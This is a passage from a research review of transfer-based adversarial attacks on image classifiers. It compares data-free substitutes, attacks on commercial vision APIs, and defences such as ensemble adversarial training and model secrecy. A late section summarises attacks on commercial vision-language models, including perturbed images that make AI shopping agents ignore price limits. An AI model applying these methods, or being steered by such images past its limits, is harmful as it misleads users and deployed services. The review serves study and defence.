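Even BFA was well behind the best attacks in other categories, which do not rely on a saliency map. MEF, which looks for perturbations that still work when slightly changed, averaged 77.5%. OPS, which combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image, averaged 91.2%. An attacker could combine these approaches, for example by applying a feature-based objective to transformed images, but Wang and colleagues did not test combinations from different categories.

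## Attacks that try to do without the training data

If transfer attacks require knowledge of the target's training data, an attack that replaces the data with something else should fail. Researchers have tried generated images, a handful of photographs, pictures of unrelated subjects, and public models trained by others. Each attack is a possible counterexample, but the strength of the evidence depends on how well the attack works, what resources it needs, and what the attacker still has to know.

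### Generating the training images

*DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) trains a substitute without any real images. The attacker starts with two untrained networks, a generator and a substitute. The generator turns random numbers into images, the target labels them, and the substitute learns from the labels. Training pushes the generator towards images for which the substitute's output differs from the target's, so it keeps producing examples that the substitute has not yet learned. Unlike Jacobian-based augmentation, the attack needs no seed images.

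Without real images to imitate, a generator can collapse, producing very similar images that the target assigns to only a few classes. DaST counters this with a separate branch of the generator for each class, all feeding the same final layers. The substitute and the generator minimise these losses:

L_D = d(T(x), D(x))

L_G = e^(−d(T(x), D(x))) + α · CE(D(x), n)

Here x is an image generated for class n, T(x) is the target's output and D(x) is the substitute's. The distance d is the cross-entropy loss between the outputs if the attacker sees only labels, and the Euclidean distance between them if the target returns probabilities. The first term of L_G is highest, at 1, when the models agree completely and d is 0, and it falls to 0.14 when d is 2. The last term, with α set to 0.2, penalises the generator if the substitute does not assign the image to class n. This term uses the substitute's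 output because the attacker cannot compute the target's gradient.

Zhou and colleagues compared DaST with a substitute trained on the target's own training images. The table shows untargeted success among images that the target originally classified correctly:

| Attack | MNIST, real data | MNIST, DaST with probabilities | MNIST, DaST with labels | CIFAR-10, real data | CIFAR-10, DaST with probabilities | CIFAR-10, DaST with labels |
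|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 59.72% | 69.76% | 35.74% | 39.10% | 39.63% | 22.65% |
| I-FGSM | 85.70% | 96.36% | 64.61% | 59.18% | 59.71% | 28.42% |
| PGD | 37.93% | 53.99% | 23.22% | 35.40% | 29.10% | 17.80% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 23.34% | 27.35% | 18.16% | 9.76% | 13.52% | 10.34% |

The attacker without data did better than the attacker with the exact training set in seven of the eight comparisons when given probabilities, but worse in seven of the eight when given only labels. The CIFAR-10 substitutes were only 25.15% and 20.35% accurate, which again shows that a poor copy can produce examples that transfer.

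The CIFAR-10 results depended heavily on the substitute's architecture. Against a VGG-16 target, I-FGSM's success rate was 59.71% with a ResNet-50 substitute, 93.13% with a VGG-13, which is closely related to the target, and 31.70% with a ResNet-18.

In its best-known result, DaST achieved a 98.35% success rate against a model hosted on Microsoft Azure, using only the model's output labels. The researchers took the model from the MNIST example in Azure's machine learning tutorial and put it online as a web service. It classified 91.93% of unaltered test images correctly, about the same as the Amazon-hosted logistic regression model that Papernot and colleagues attacked. The result shows that DaST works on a model whose design the attacker does not know, but it is weak evidence of how well DaST would work on commercial classifiers for harder tasks.

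DaST also needed 20 million queries to reach this rate when it used the target's labels, or more than 300 for every image in the MNIST training set. When it used probabilities, success levelled off after 2 million. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker can make any number of adversarial examples without further queries. The Boundary Attack, which uses no substitute, fooled the same model every time with perturbations of similar size and about 671 queries per image. An attacker would have to attack roughly 30,000 images before DaST needed fewer queries in total.

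The attacker still has to know the input format and the number of classes, because the generator has one branch per class. The published algorithm also stops based on the substitute's accuracy and attack success, and measuring these requires some real images. An attacker who has none could stop after a fixed number of rounds instead.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Data*, tried to make the generated images more varied. In their generator, the class label influences every layer that builds up the image. A second network has to recover from each image the random numbers and label that produced it, which makes the generator less likely to turn different numbers into the same image. A further penalty keeps images of different classes apart. The attacker also trains the substitute on its own current adversarial examples, which lie close to the class boundaries.

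The changes to the generator account for most of the improvement. In a test on MNIST, they raised the success rate of untargeted attacks from 29.42% to 62.82%, and adding adversarial examples raised it to 66.31%. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding rates were 8.27%, 31.27% and 35.48%.

The next table compares substitutes trained on different images, all labelled with the target's probabilities. The attack was PGD, and the targets were ResNets. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

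| Images used to train the substitute | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's training set | 34.81% | 32.66% | 18.33% | 12.86% |
| ImageNet | 31.39% | 34.01% | 20.93% | 21.75% |
| Jacobian-based augmentation | 59.77% | 33.91% | 28.11% | 26.54% |
| DaST | 59.62% | 42.77% | 26.18% | 28.81% |
| Wang and colleagues' generator | 70.27% | 46.82% | 39.29% | 34.28% |

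In these tests, attacks that used the exact training set were among the least successful. Wang and colleagues suggest that real images are too few and too alike to reveal where the target's decision boundaries lie. But the baseline looks weak, since ordinary CIFAR-10 substitutes were more than twice as successful in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, although the attack settings may not be comparable. The new generator's advantage over DaST is better evidence, since both methods use generated images. Wang and colleagues do not report how many queries the generator needs in total. Without the target's output probabilities, the generator's success rate on the same four targets fell to between 23.38% and 40.96%.

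### A few images and no queries

A no-box attacker cannot query the target and has neither its parameters nor its training data. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) gives such an attacker at most 20 labelled images from two classes, including the image it will alter. The attacker trains a new substitute for every adversarial example.

An ordinary classifier trained on 20 images mostly memorises them. Li and colleagues instead use an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and builds a new image from the code. They choose one image from each class as its prototype, and train the network to turn every image into the prototype of its class:

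L = average of ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − p(yᵢ)‖²

Enc produces the code, Dec builds the image, and p(yᵢ) is the prototype for the class of image xᵢ. The network has to distinguish the two classes to produce the right prototype. On images it had not seen, it favoured the correct class 73.12% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The attacker then alters the image so that the output moves away from the correct prototype and towards images of the other class. A final stage amplifies the resulting change in the code.

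The researchers altered 5,000 ImageNet pictures and measured the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers on them. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack:

| Substitute | Training images | Targets' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.29% |
| Auto-encoder that rebuilds its input | 20 | 57.78% |
| Auto-encoder that reassembles shuffled pieces | 20 | 46.04% |
| Auto-encoder that turns rotated images upright | 20 | 45.35% |
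| Auto-encoder with one pair of prototypes | 20 | 33.94% |
| Auto-encoder with 20 pairs of prototypes | 20 | 31.26% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 1.2 million | 36.26% |

Small substitutes trained on twenty images gave the attacker slightly better results than a ResNet-50 trained on the targets' entire training set. The comparison favours the small substitutes, though, because the attack on the ResNet-50 was plain I-FGSM, without the stage that amplifies changes inside the network. The perturbations were also large, up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness levels. Each altered image required up to 15,000 training steps.

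The attack also worked on faces, using substitutes that were each trained on ten photographs of two people. It reduced the accuracy of Clarifai's commercial celebrity recognition system from 100% to 15.40%, while a substitute trained on millions of faces reduced it to 14.29%. The gap was wider with a smaller perturbation limit of 0.08, where accuracy was 33.67% with the ten-photograph substitutes and 21.85% with the one trained on millions of faces.

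These attackers had some knowledge of the data. The ImageNet pictures came from the validation set, so they were new samples from the distribution the target models were trained on. The face photographs came from a different collection than the one used to train the study's two open-source face recognition models, so they were related data. But the attackers used very few images, and Li and colleagues report that the attack still worked reasonably well with two in total. One of those is the picture the attacker wants to alter, which every attacker already has.

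*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that needs neither training images nor a substitute model. The attack fooled ten well-known ImageNet models 98.13% of the time on average, 29.39 percentage points more than the best earlier no-box attack. By the usual definition it is not a transfer attack, because nothing transfers from one model to another. But it shows that an attacker who cannot see or query the target may not need a substitute, or data to train one.

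### Unlabelled images and a few hundred queries

Attackers can often find images of the right kind more easily than they can label them. In *SemiAdv* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the attacker has the target model label a small random selection of the images and uses the rest without labels. The attacker sends each selected image once and sees only the label.

During training, the substitute guesses the missing labels. It classifies several cropped or resized versions of the same image, and the attacker averages the resulting probabilities. A sharpening step then makes the guess more decisive:

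p_k = p̄_k^(1/T) / Σ p̄_j^(1/T)

Here p̄_k is the average probability of class k and T is 0.5, so the formula squares each average and rescales the results to sum to 1. Averages of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The substitute learns from these guesses, the target's labels, and blends of pairs of images.

The table gives untargeted success, averaged over several combinations of target and substitute architecture:

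| Queries | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.38% | 74.17% | 47.47% |
| 200 | 82.34% | 76.06% | 62.05% |
| 400 | 84.55% | 78.49% | 73.75% |
| 800 | 85.92% | 82.12% | 78.87% |
| 1,600 | 91.29% | 84.91% | 84.26% |

On CIFAR-10, 1,600 queries produced a substitute that agreed with the target on 84.87% of test images. In tests by Kariyappa and colleagues, Jacobian-based augmentation had produced a much worse substitute with four times as many queries.

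SemiAdv reduces an attacker's need for labels and queries, but not for data. Fan and colleagues say that attackers can collect unlabelled images from public sources, but their experiments did not use such images. They split each dataset's training set in half, trained the target on one half and gave the other to the attacker. The attacker therefore had 25,000 to 30,000 fresh samples from the target's distribution, far more than Papernot and colleagues used.

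The paper also exaggerates its advantage over DaST. It lists DaST's success rates as 53.99% on MNIST and 29.10% on CIFAR-10, but those are DaST's results with PGD. With I-FGSM, DaST reached 96.36% and 59.71%. The paper's method does use fewer queries than DaST, which used millions.

### Generators trained on other images

Another approach is to train a perturbation generator, like those behind some sparse attacks, on images from a different domain than the target's training data. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, used about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comic book pages or 10,000 chest X-rays. The generator learns to fool a fixed classifier, with a loss that depends on how much the perturbation lowers the classifier's score for the original class relative to its scores for the other classes. The attacker then uses the generator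 to perturb ordinary photographs and submits the results to ImageNet classifiers.

The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to about 99%, but the fixed classifier used for those results had been trained on ImageNet. A generator trained on comics against a VGG-16 changed that model's predictions on 99.83% of ImageNet images. It also changed the predictions of a VGG-19 on 99.56% of them, but those of a ResNet-152 on only 58.18%. Training the generator on ImageNet photographs instead gave rates of 99.75%, 99.44% and 52.64%, respectively. The choice of training images hardly mattered because the classifier already contained the information about ImageNet that the attacker needed.

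Naseer and colleagues also ran a stricter test with ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the fixed classifier. Neither the images nor the classifier was then obviously related to the target's task. With changes limited to 10 brightness levels, the generator trained on comics changed a ResNet-50's prediction 33.69% of the time, compared with 22.00% for the generator trained on X-rays and 18.06% for random noise. At a limit of 32 levels, the rates were 71.91% for comics, 62.17% for X-rays and 47.21% for noise. The attack therefore still transfers to some extent without relevant data, but much of its success at the larger limit comes from the size of the change.

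In *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (BIA), Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used ImageNet and models trained on it to attack classifiers for other tasks, without knowing what those tasks were. The generator learns to alter images so that their middle-layer features differ as much as possible from those of the originals. The researchers chose middle layers because their features are more general than the final output, which depends on ImageNet's classes. One variant also randomly changes the brightness and contrast of the training images to imitate other datasets.

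The table shows this variant's results with a VGG-16 substitute and a limit of 10 levels. The figures for birds, cars and aircraft are averages over three targets.

| Target's task | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 93.78% | 52.81% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 74.27% | 20.82% |
| STL-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 77.59% | 67.55% |
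| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.03% | 88.03% |
| Bird species | 86.91% | 42.45% |
| Car models | 93.56% | 48.88% |
| Aircraft models | 92.07% | 38.17% |

ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, so the attacker had related data for most of these tasks without choosing it for that purpose. House numbers look much less like ImageNet photographs, and the house-number classifier lost little accuracy. Similar subjects were not always enough, since the attack also did not succeed on STL-10, which consists of animals and vehicles.

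The choice of substitute strongly affected results on the specialised tasks. With a DenseNet-169 as the substitute and a variant of the attack that concentrates on the features most common across the network's feature maps, BIA reduced average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft from 90.85% to 20.75%. Developers often build such specialised classifiers by fine-tuning ImageNet models. If the developers of these targets did so, the targets and the substitute would both derive from ImageNet training, which might explain part of the result.

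*NAT* (2025) describes a newer generator that learns to disrupt individual neurons. With one attempt per image, it reduced average accuracy on the same three specialised tasks to 40.94%, compared with 50.93% for BIA and 70.67% for Naseer and colleagues' method. The BIA figure closely matches the result for BIA's basic version with a VGG-16, so the comparison leaves out BIA's strongest results. When the attacker could test several versions of each image on the target, *NAT* reduced accuracy further, to 17.97% with 10 queries per image and 12.38% with 40.

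### Public models as substitutes

In *Exploiting Pre-Trained Models and Low-Frequency Preference for Cost-Effective Transfer-based Attack*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that an attacker rarely knows the target's dataset and may be unable to collect a similar one. Their attack, CTA, uses a public model as it is. They chose the image half of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents the image's content without assigning it to one of the target's classes, so the attacker does not need to know those classes.

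CTA changes the image so that its embedding points in a different direction from the original's. It also shortens the embedding, on the assumption that a classifier is less confident in any answer when the embedding is short. At each of ten steps, the attacker adds ten samples of random noise to the image, computes a gradient for each and averages the gradients' signs. The noise is meant to suppress fine detail in the gradient, because networks tend to differ more in their response to fine detail than to broad patterns. The attack takes about five seconds per image on one graphics processor and needs no training or queries.

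With a limit of 16 levels, 14 ordinary ImageNet models misclassified between 39.0% and 90.0% of the altered images. The range was 42.86% to 60.94% on CIFAR-10, 55.43% to 76.40% on bird species, and only 17.08% to 20.20% on house numbers. These rates include images that the target models would have misclassified anyway. Fan and colleagues attribute the poor result on house numbers to CLIP's training data, which contained few images of digits.

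They also repeated the attack with public models trained on ImageNet. Against an ImageNet ResNet-50, an Inception-v3 substitute succeeded 63.6% of the time and a VGG-19 57.0%, while CLIP, which was trained on a broader dataset, reached 68.6%. An attacker without the target's dataset can therefore have a more effective substitute than models trained on that dataset. The substitutes differ in architecture as well as training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

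### Where the requirement goes

The attacks differ in what they use instead of the target's training data, and in how much the attacker still knows about that data:

| Attack | Replacement for the training data | Queries | Attacker's knowledge of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaST and its 2021 successor | Generated images | 2 to 20 million for DaST | The task only, plus the number of classes |
| Li and colleagues | Up to 20 labelled images | None | Fresh samples for ImageNet, related data for faces |
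| Hybrid image transformation | None | None | The task only |
| SemiAdv | 25,000 to 30,000 images, mostly unlabelled | 100 to 1,600 | Fresh samples |
| Naseer and colleagues, ImageNet classifier | Paintings or comics | None | The exact training set, through the public classifier |
| Naseer and colleagues, ChexNet | Comics, paintings or X-rays | None | The task only |
| BIA and *NAT* | ImageNet and models trained on it | None for BIA, 1 to 40 per image for *NAT* | Related data for most targets |
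| CTA | CLIP | None | The task only, but CLIP has usually learned from related data |

The ChexNet experiment and the hybrid transformation come closest to removing the need for training-data knowledge. The ChexNet experiment is a true transfer attack but a weak one, while the hybrid transformation is strong but does not use a substitute model. Li and colleagues' attack needs so few images that keeping a dataset secret could hardly prevent it.

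DaST replaces the training data with queries, which a service can limit or charge for, while SemiAdv uses more data to save queries. Attacks based on ImageNet models or CLIP do not require the attacker to collect or even know about the relevant images, but whoever trained the public model must have included them in its training data.

Attackers who used ImageNet models or CLIP against house-number classifiers had little success without queries. When Kariyappa and colleagues could query such a classifier, photographs of animals and vehicles were enough for them to make an accurate copy of it. An attacker facing an unusual task may therefore need related data or many queries, while for ordinary photographs a free public model can often replace both.

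## Tests on deployed services and the value of secrecy

Public models are also the usual substitutes in attacks on commercial services, whose training data outsiders cannot see. The trials on MetaMind, Amazon, Google and Azure provide little evidence about whether an attacker can succeed without that data, because the researchers had created the target models themselves using MNIST. Other trials targeted services that companies had trained on their own undisclosed data.

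### Clarifai

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked Clarifai's general image classifier. They did not know its training data or the type of model it used, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. They used public ImageNet classifiers as substitutes and did not query Clarifai to train or adjust them.

Liu and colleagues started with 100 ImageNet photographs that all their models classified correctly and whose Clarifai labels also looked correct to them. From each photograph, they made one untargeted and one targeted adversarial example using VGG-16, and another such pair using an ensemble of four models. The targeted ensemble attack looks for a perturbation that raises the average probability the models give to the chosen class. The researchers reasoned that a perturbation that fools several models is more likely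 to fool another one.

Most untargeted examples fooled Clarifai. The targeted examples made it return labels unrelated to the true content 57% of the time with VGG-16 and 76% with the ensemble. Labels close to the attacker's chosen class were much rarer, at 2% and 18%. In one success, the attackers altered a picture of rose hips so that it would be classified as "stupa", a Buddhist monument, and Clarifai's labels included "Buddha" and "temple".

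The researchers judged these results by eye. The perturbations were large, with a root mean square change in colour values of about 24 out of 255 levels for the VGG-16 examples and 31 for the ensemble's. The extra distortion might partly explain why the ensemble's examples misled Clarifai more often. It is less likely to explain why they were better at producing labels the attacker chose, because larger perturbations made on a single model did not help such labels transfer in the researchers' own tests.

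The trial shows that an attacker does not need the exact training set, or even the target's list of classes. The attackers still had related data, since ImageNet contains the kinds of everyday objects that a general image classifier has to recognise.

### Four commercial vision services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, ran a much larger trial on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. They trained substitutes for object classification on about 5,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and substitutes for classifying faces as male or female on 10,000 pictures from Adience, a public collection of faces. Amazon, by comparison, says it has access to billions of images a day.

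They varied the substitute's architecture and depth, whether it was pretrained on all of ImageNet, and whether its training set included transformed or adversarial images. With nine attack algorithms, this gave 180 combinations. For each task, they applied every combination to the same 200 images, producing 36,000 adversarial examples.

Measuring success was difficult because the services return several labels with confidence scores, and these labels do not match ImageNet's. For example, a service might correctly label a baseball as "sports". Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable labels for each class by hand. They counted an image as misclassified if none of these labels appeared with enough confidence, and as matched if the service returned a label for the wrong class that the substitute model had assigned. They calculated both rates over all the altered images, including any that a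 service would have misclassified without the alteration.

The first two columns of results are averages over all the attacks on ResNet substitutes. The last column comes from a separate test with random noise.

| Service | Misclassified | Matched | Misclassified, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
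| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

On faces, the average rates were between 2.8% and 11.7%. Google did not offer this function.

In the noise test, the researchers randomly raised or lowered every colour value by 0.1, about 25 of 255 levels, and drew new noise until it fooled the substitute or they had made 1,000 attempts. This method uses no gradient, but it beat the average attack on every service. The perturbations compared were not equal in size, because some of the nine algorithms deliberately keep theirs very small. Still, the result suggests that large perturbations succeed partly by causing general damage to the image, which requires little knowledge of the target or its data.

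The amount of related data made little difference. Substitutes pretrained on all of ImageNet, which has more than a million images, had a misclassification rate 1.8 percentage points lower than the others and a matching rate 2.0 points higher. The choice of service accounted for 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates, and the attack algorithm for 24.3%. Pretraining and changes to the dataset together accounted for 1.1%. However, all the object substitutes were trained on ImageNet photographs, so Mao and colleagues did not test an attacker with a worse source of data.

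Several laboratory findings did not carry over to the services:

| Laboratory finding | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| FGSM transfers better than PGD, and PGD better than Carlini and Wagner's attack | Largely confirmed |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Partly confirmed: matching rates were low but clearly above zero |
| Simpler substitutes work better | Not confirmed for objects: depth made no difference for ResNets, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGGs |
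| VGG substitutes transfer best | Not confirmed: no architecture was consistently best |
| A higher L-infinity limit improves transfer | Partly confirmed: success depended much more on the L2 length |
| A larger gap between the substitute's top two logits improves transfer | Not confirmed: the gap between probabilities was a better guide |

Some of these conflicts may come from different definitions. Demontis and colleagues defined a simple substitute as one whose loss varies little between training samples, while Mao and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of layers and weights. Mao and colleagues' matching rate is also easier to achieve than ordinary targeted success, because it accepts whatever wrong class the substitute predicted.

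### Vision-language models

By 2026, researchers were also attacking commercial vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. These models typically pass the image through an encoder like CLIP's and feed the output to a language model. An attacker can perturb an image until public encoders represent it as something else, then submit it to a commercial model without knowing which encoder the model uses.

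*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested such perturbations on three commercial models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. Attacks that transferred to open models were less effective against these, so the researchers strengthened every method by using several substitutes and randomly varying the input. The strengthened versions of two earlier attacks had success rates of 45.7% and 64.3% in the commercial tests, and the new attack outperformed earlier encoder-based attacks against all three models.

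*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) describes image perturbations that make AI agents disregard price limits. The attack worked much better with several substitute models than with one. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded 13% of the time with Qwen-VL alone, 16% with LLaVA-1.6 alone, and 41% with both. Adding two more models raised the rate only to 45%. The paper presents these figures as rounded and descriptive.

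Other researchers report much higher rates. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier paper whose title gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) adds small versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to the targets. The attacks have different goals, so their success rates do not show whether commercial models are becoming easier or harder to fool.

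### Shared data or shared architecture

Public encoders may give attackers knowledge of a commercial model's training distribution. CLIP learned from a huge number of captioned web images, and commercial developers are likely to use many similar images, or even some of the same ones. An attacker who downloads CLIP benefits from this related data, and possibly from part of the exact training set, without collecting any images. CLIP-based attacks have performed poorly on house-number classifiers, which is consistent with this.

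But the substitute and the target may also have similar encoders, or the commercial developer may have started from a public encoder. Fine-tuned speech models have proved vulnerable to attackers who know which public model they started from. A high transfer rate against a commercial model is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) offers some evidence that training matters. Its attack is designed to make a model match images with the wrong captions. When the task was to find the caption for an image, perturbations crafted on a transformer-based CLIP model succeeded 83.52% of the time against a convolutional CLIP model and 32.01% of the time against ALBEF, a different vision-language model.

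OpenAI trained both CLIP models on the same collection, and the attack transferred well between them despite their very different architectures. However, the two models also shared a training objective, and ALBEF's was different. In the reverse direction, from ALBEF to the transformer version of CLIP, the rate was 62.33%. As with the detectors of edited photographs, similarity between datasets cannot explain a difference between the two directions.

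A test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* has the same problem. The paper's attack succeeded 82% of the time against a CLIP encoder, 52% against EVA-CLIP, 45% against SigLIP and 39% against InternViT. The paper suggests that the attack partly exploits the way CLIP represents images. But the encoders differ in training data, training method and size, and any of these differences could have caused the drop.

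*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP with three versions that other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned, using the same language model with each. Perturbations crafted on ordinary CLIP fooled the systems with fine-tuned encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Perturbations crafted on one fine-tuned encoder fooled the others 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% for direct attacks. All four encoders had the same architecture and a common origin in CLIP's training data, so some kinds of later training can largely prevent transfer even between models that share both.

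Researchers could separate the effects of data and architecture by training two architectures on each of two collections that share no images or captions, with the same objective and amount of data. If attacks transferred between different architectures with the same data but not between identical architectures with different data, shared data would be the better explanation. The researchers would also need to train each encoder several times from different initial weights, to see how much of the difference was due to chance. For a commercial model, only the developer could confirm how much data the target and the substitute shared.

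### Hiding the data and the weights

Hiding the training data did not protect Clarifai, and it gave the four vision services partial protection at best. How much it helped them is unknown, because nobody could run the same attacks with the services' own data for comparison. The closest substitute for that comparison is the speech recognition experiment by Nafez and colleagues, in which lacking the target's training data weakened the attack about half as much as lacking its weights.

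Some defences are designed for a developer who keeps the weights secret. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) aimed to prevent gradient masking in adversarial training with single-step attacks such as FGSM. The masking arises because the model's own gradient shapes its training examples. Their method adds examples crafted on other, fixed models, whose gradients the new model cannot influence.

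The researchers tested this on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 16 levels. The table shows the share of images that each model misclassified. The last column gives the result of the most successful of 20 transfer attacks, which used substitute models that were not used in the defence.

| Model and training | No attack | Single-step attack on its own gradient | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
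| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training gave the best protection against transfer attacks for both architectures. The substitutes were also trained on ImageNet, so the defence worked even though the attacker effectively had the exact training set. Tramèr and colleagues also prove a bound on the error under future transfer attacks, provided those attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training.

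The defence still depends on keeping the model's weights secret. An attacker who has the weights can get around the gradient masking by taking a small random step away from the image before following the gradient. This raised the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, and the ensemble-trained versions were about as vulnerable.

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 defences in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues then published the model's weights, so other competitors could attack it directly. In the final round, one team added random changes to each image before passing it to the released model, and this defence kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack. The overall winner had a higher average accuracy but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. These results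 cannot show the effect of publishing the weights, because the attacks and defences also changed between rounds.

*PubDef* (2023) takes the idea further by assuming that attackers will use public models as substitutes. The defender can download the same models and train against attacks from them. *PubDef* groups the models by how they were made robust, if at all, and uses one from each group rather than all of them. If attacks from another model in a group do more damage, the defender swaps it in. The defense does not depend on whether the attacker knows the training data, but it could be less effective against an attacker who trains a new substitute unlike any of the public ones.

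### Hiding the defence

A company might also keep secret whether it has defended its model. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied this choice with nine attacks and 181 image classifiers. They say that transfer attacks need no queries or access to the target's weights, and "only need access to the training data". Their experiments do not test this claim, because the substitutes and targets were built for the same public datasets.

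The next table shows the average share of images that the targets misclassified, including those they would have misclassified without an attack. The defended substitute had the median robustness of the available defended models.

| Target | No attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 26.83% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 21.28% |
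| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 32.38% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 32.56% |

Attacks worked best when the substitute was defended if the target was, and undefended if it was not. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended substitutes and so underestimated the threat to defended models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an undefended substitute raised the error of defended targets by 4.61 percentage points, compared with 17.19 for the best attack with a defended substitute.

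Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate what secrecy is worth. The attacker wants to maximise the target's error and the defender wants to minimise it. For VNI-FGSM, a gradient attack, the errors on ImageNet were:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who announces a defended model should expect an attack from a defended substitute and an error of 36.41%. The announcement makes this a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move. If neither player sees the other's choice, the defender does best by choosing randomly, with a 21.53% chance of using an undefended model and a defended one otherwise. An undefended substitute then causes an average error of 0.2153 × 58.16% + 0.7847 × 30.01% = 36.07%, and a defended substitute causes the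 same. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

Secrecy therefore helped the defender by only 0.34 percentage points in this example. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, it helped in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

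Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security, but the harm they measured is tiny. The harm also depends on the defender sometimes deploying an undefended model. A defender who always uses a defended model gains nothing from secrecy against an attacker who expects this. Secrecy would help more against an attacker who guesses wrong, since attacks built on an undefended substitute cause an error of only 30.01% on a defended target. Revealing which defence the defender uses might do more harm than revealing that there is one, but Fenaux and colleagues did not test this.

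### Are robust models better substitutes?

Fenaux and colleagues seem to disagree with *Defense That Attacks* about adversarially trained substitutes. *Defense That Attacks* used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same four small architectures to attack larger ImageNet models. Adversarially trained targets kept an average accuracy of 48.09% under attacks made with ordinary substitutes, but only 13.16% under attacks made with adversarially trained ones. Ordinary targets averaged 32.88% and 26.58%, respectively.

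The studies agree that defended substitutes work better against defended targets. They conflict over undefended targets, where *Defense That Attacks* found a modest advantage for adversarially trained substitutes and Fenaux and colleagues found a large disadvantage. Their designs differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | *Defense That Attacks* | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Defended substitutes | Four, adversarially trained with changes of up to 2 levels | Three per dataset in the main test, from a public collection of robust models |
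| Ordinary substitutes | The same four architectures | Different models, usually those chosen by each attack's designers |
| Attack | One | Nine |
| Largest change to each colour value | 16 levels | 4 levels on ImageNet, 8 on CIFAR-10 |

The first difference fits the finding in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that a little adversarial training improves a substitute but a lot makes it worse. *Defense That Attacks* used light training, while the public collection ranks models by their resistance to changes of 4 levels on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10. *Defense That Attacks* also matched the architectures, which makes it the better test of how adversarial training affects a substitute. Fenaux and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks.

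The size of the perturbation probably matters too. Wang and colleagues ran PGD on a robust transformer with changes of up to 16 levels, and the resulting images fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average. Images made with the same attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary classifiers 6.2% of the time. With changes limited to 4 levels, images made with a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Robust models may therefore need large perturbations to be good substitutes for attacking ordinary targets, but this evidence is only suggestive because the substitutes had different architectures.

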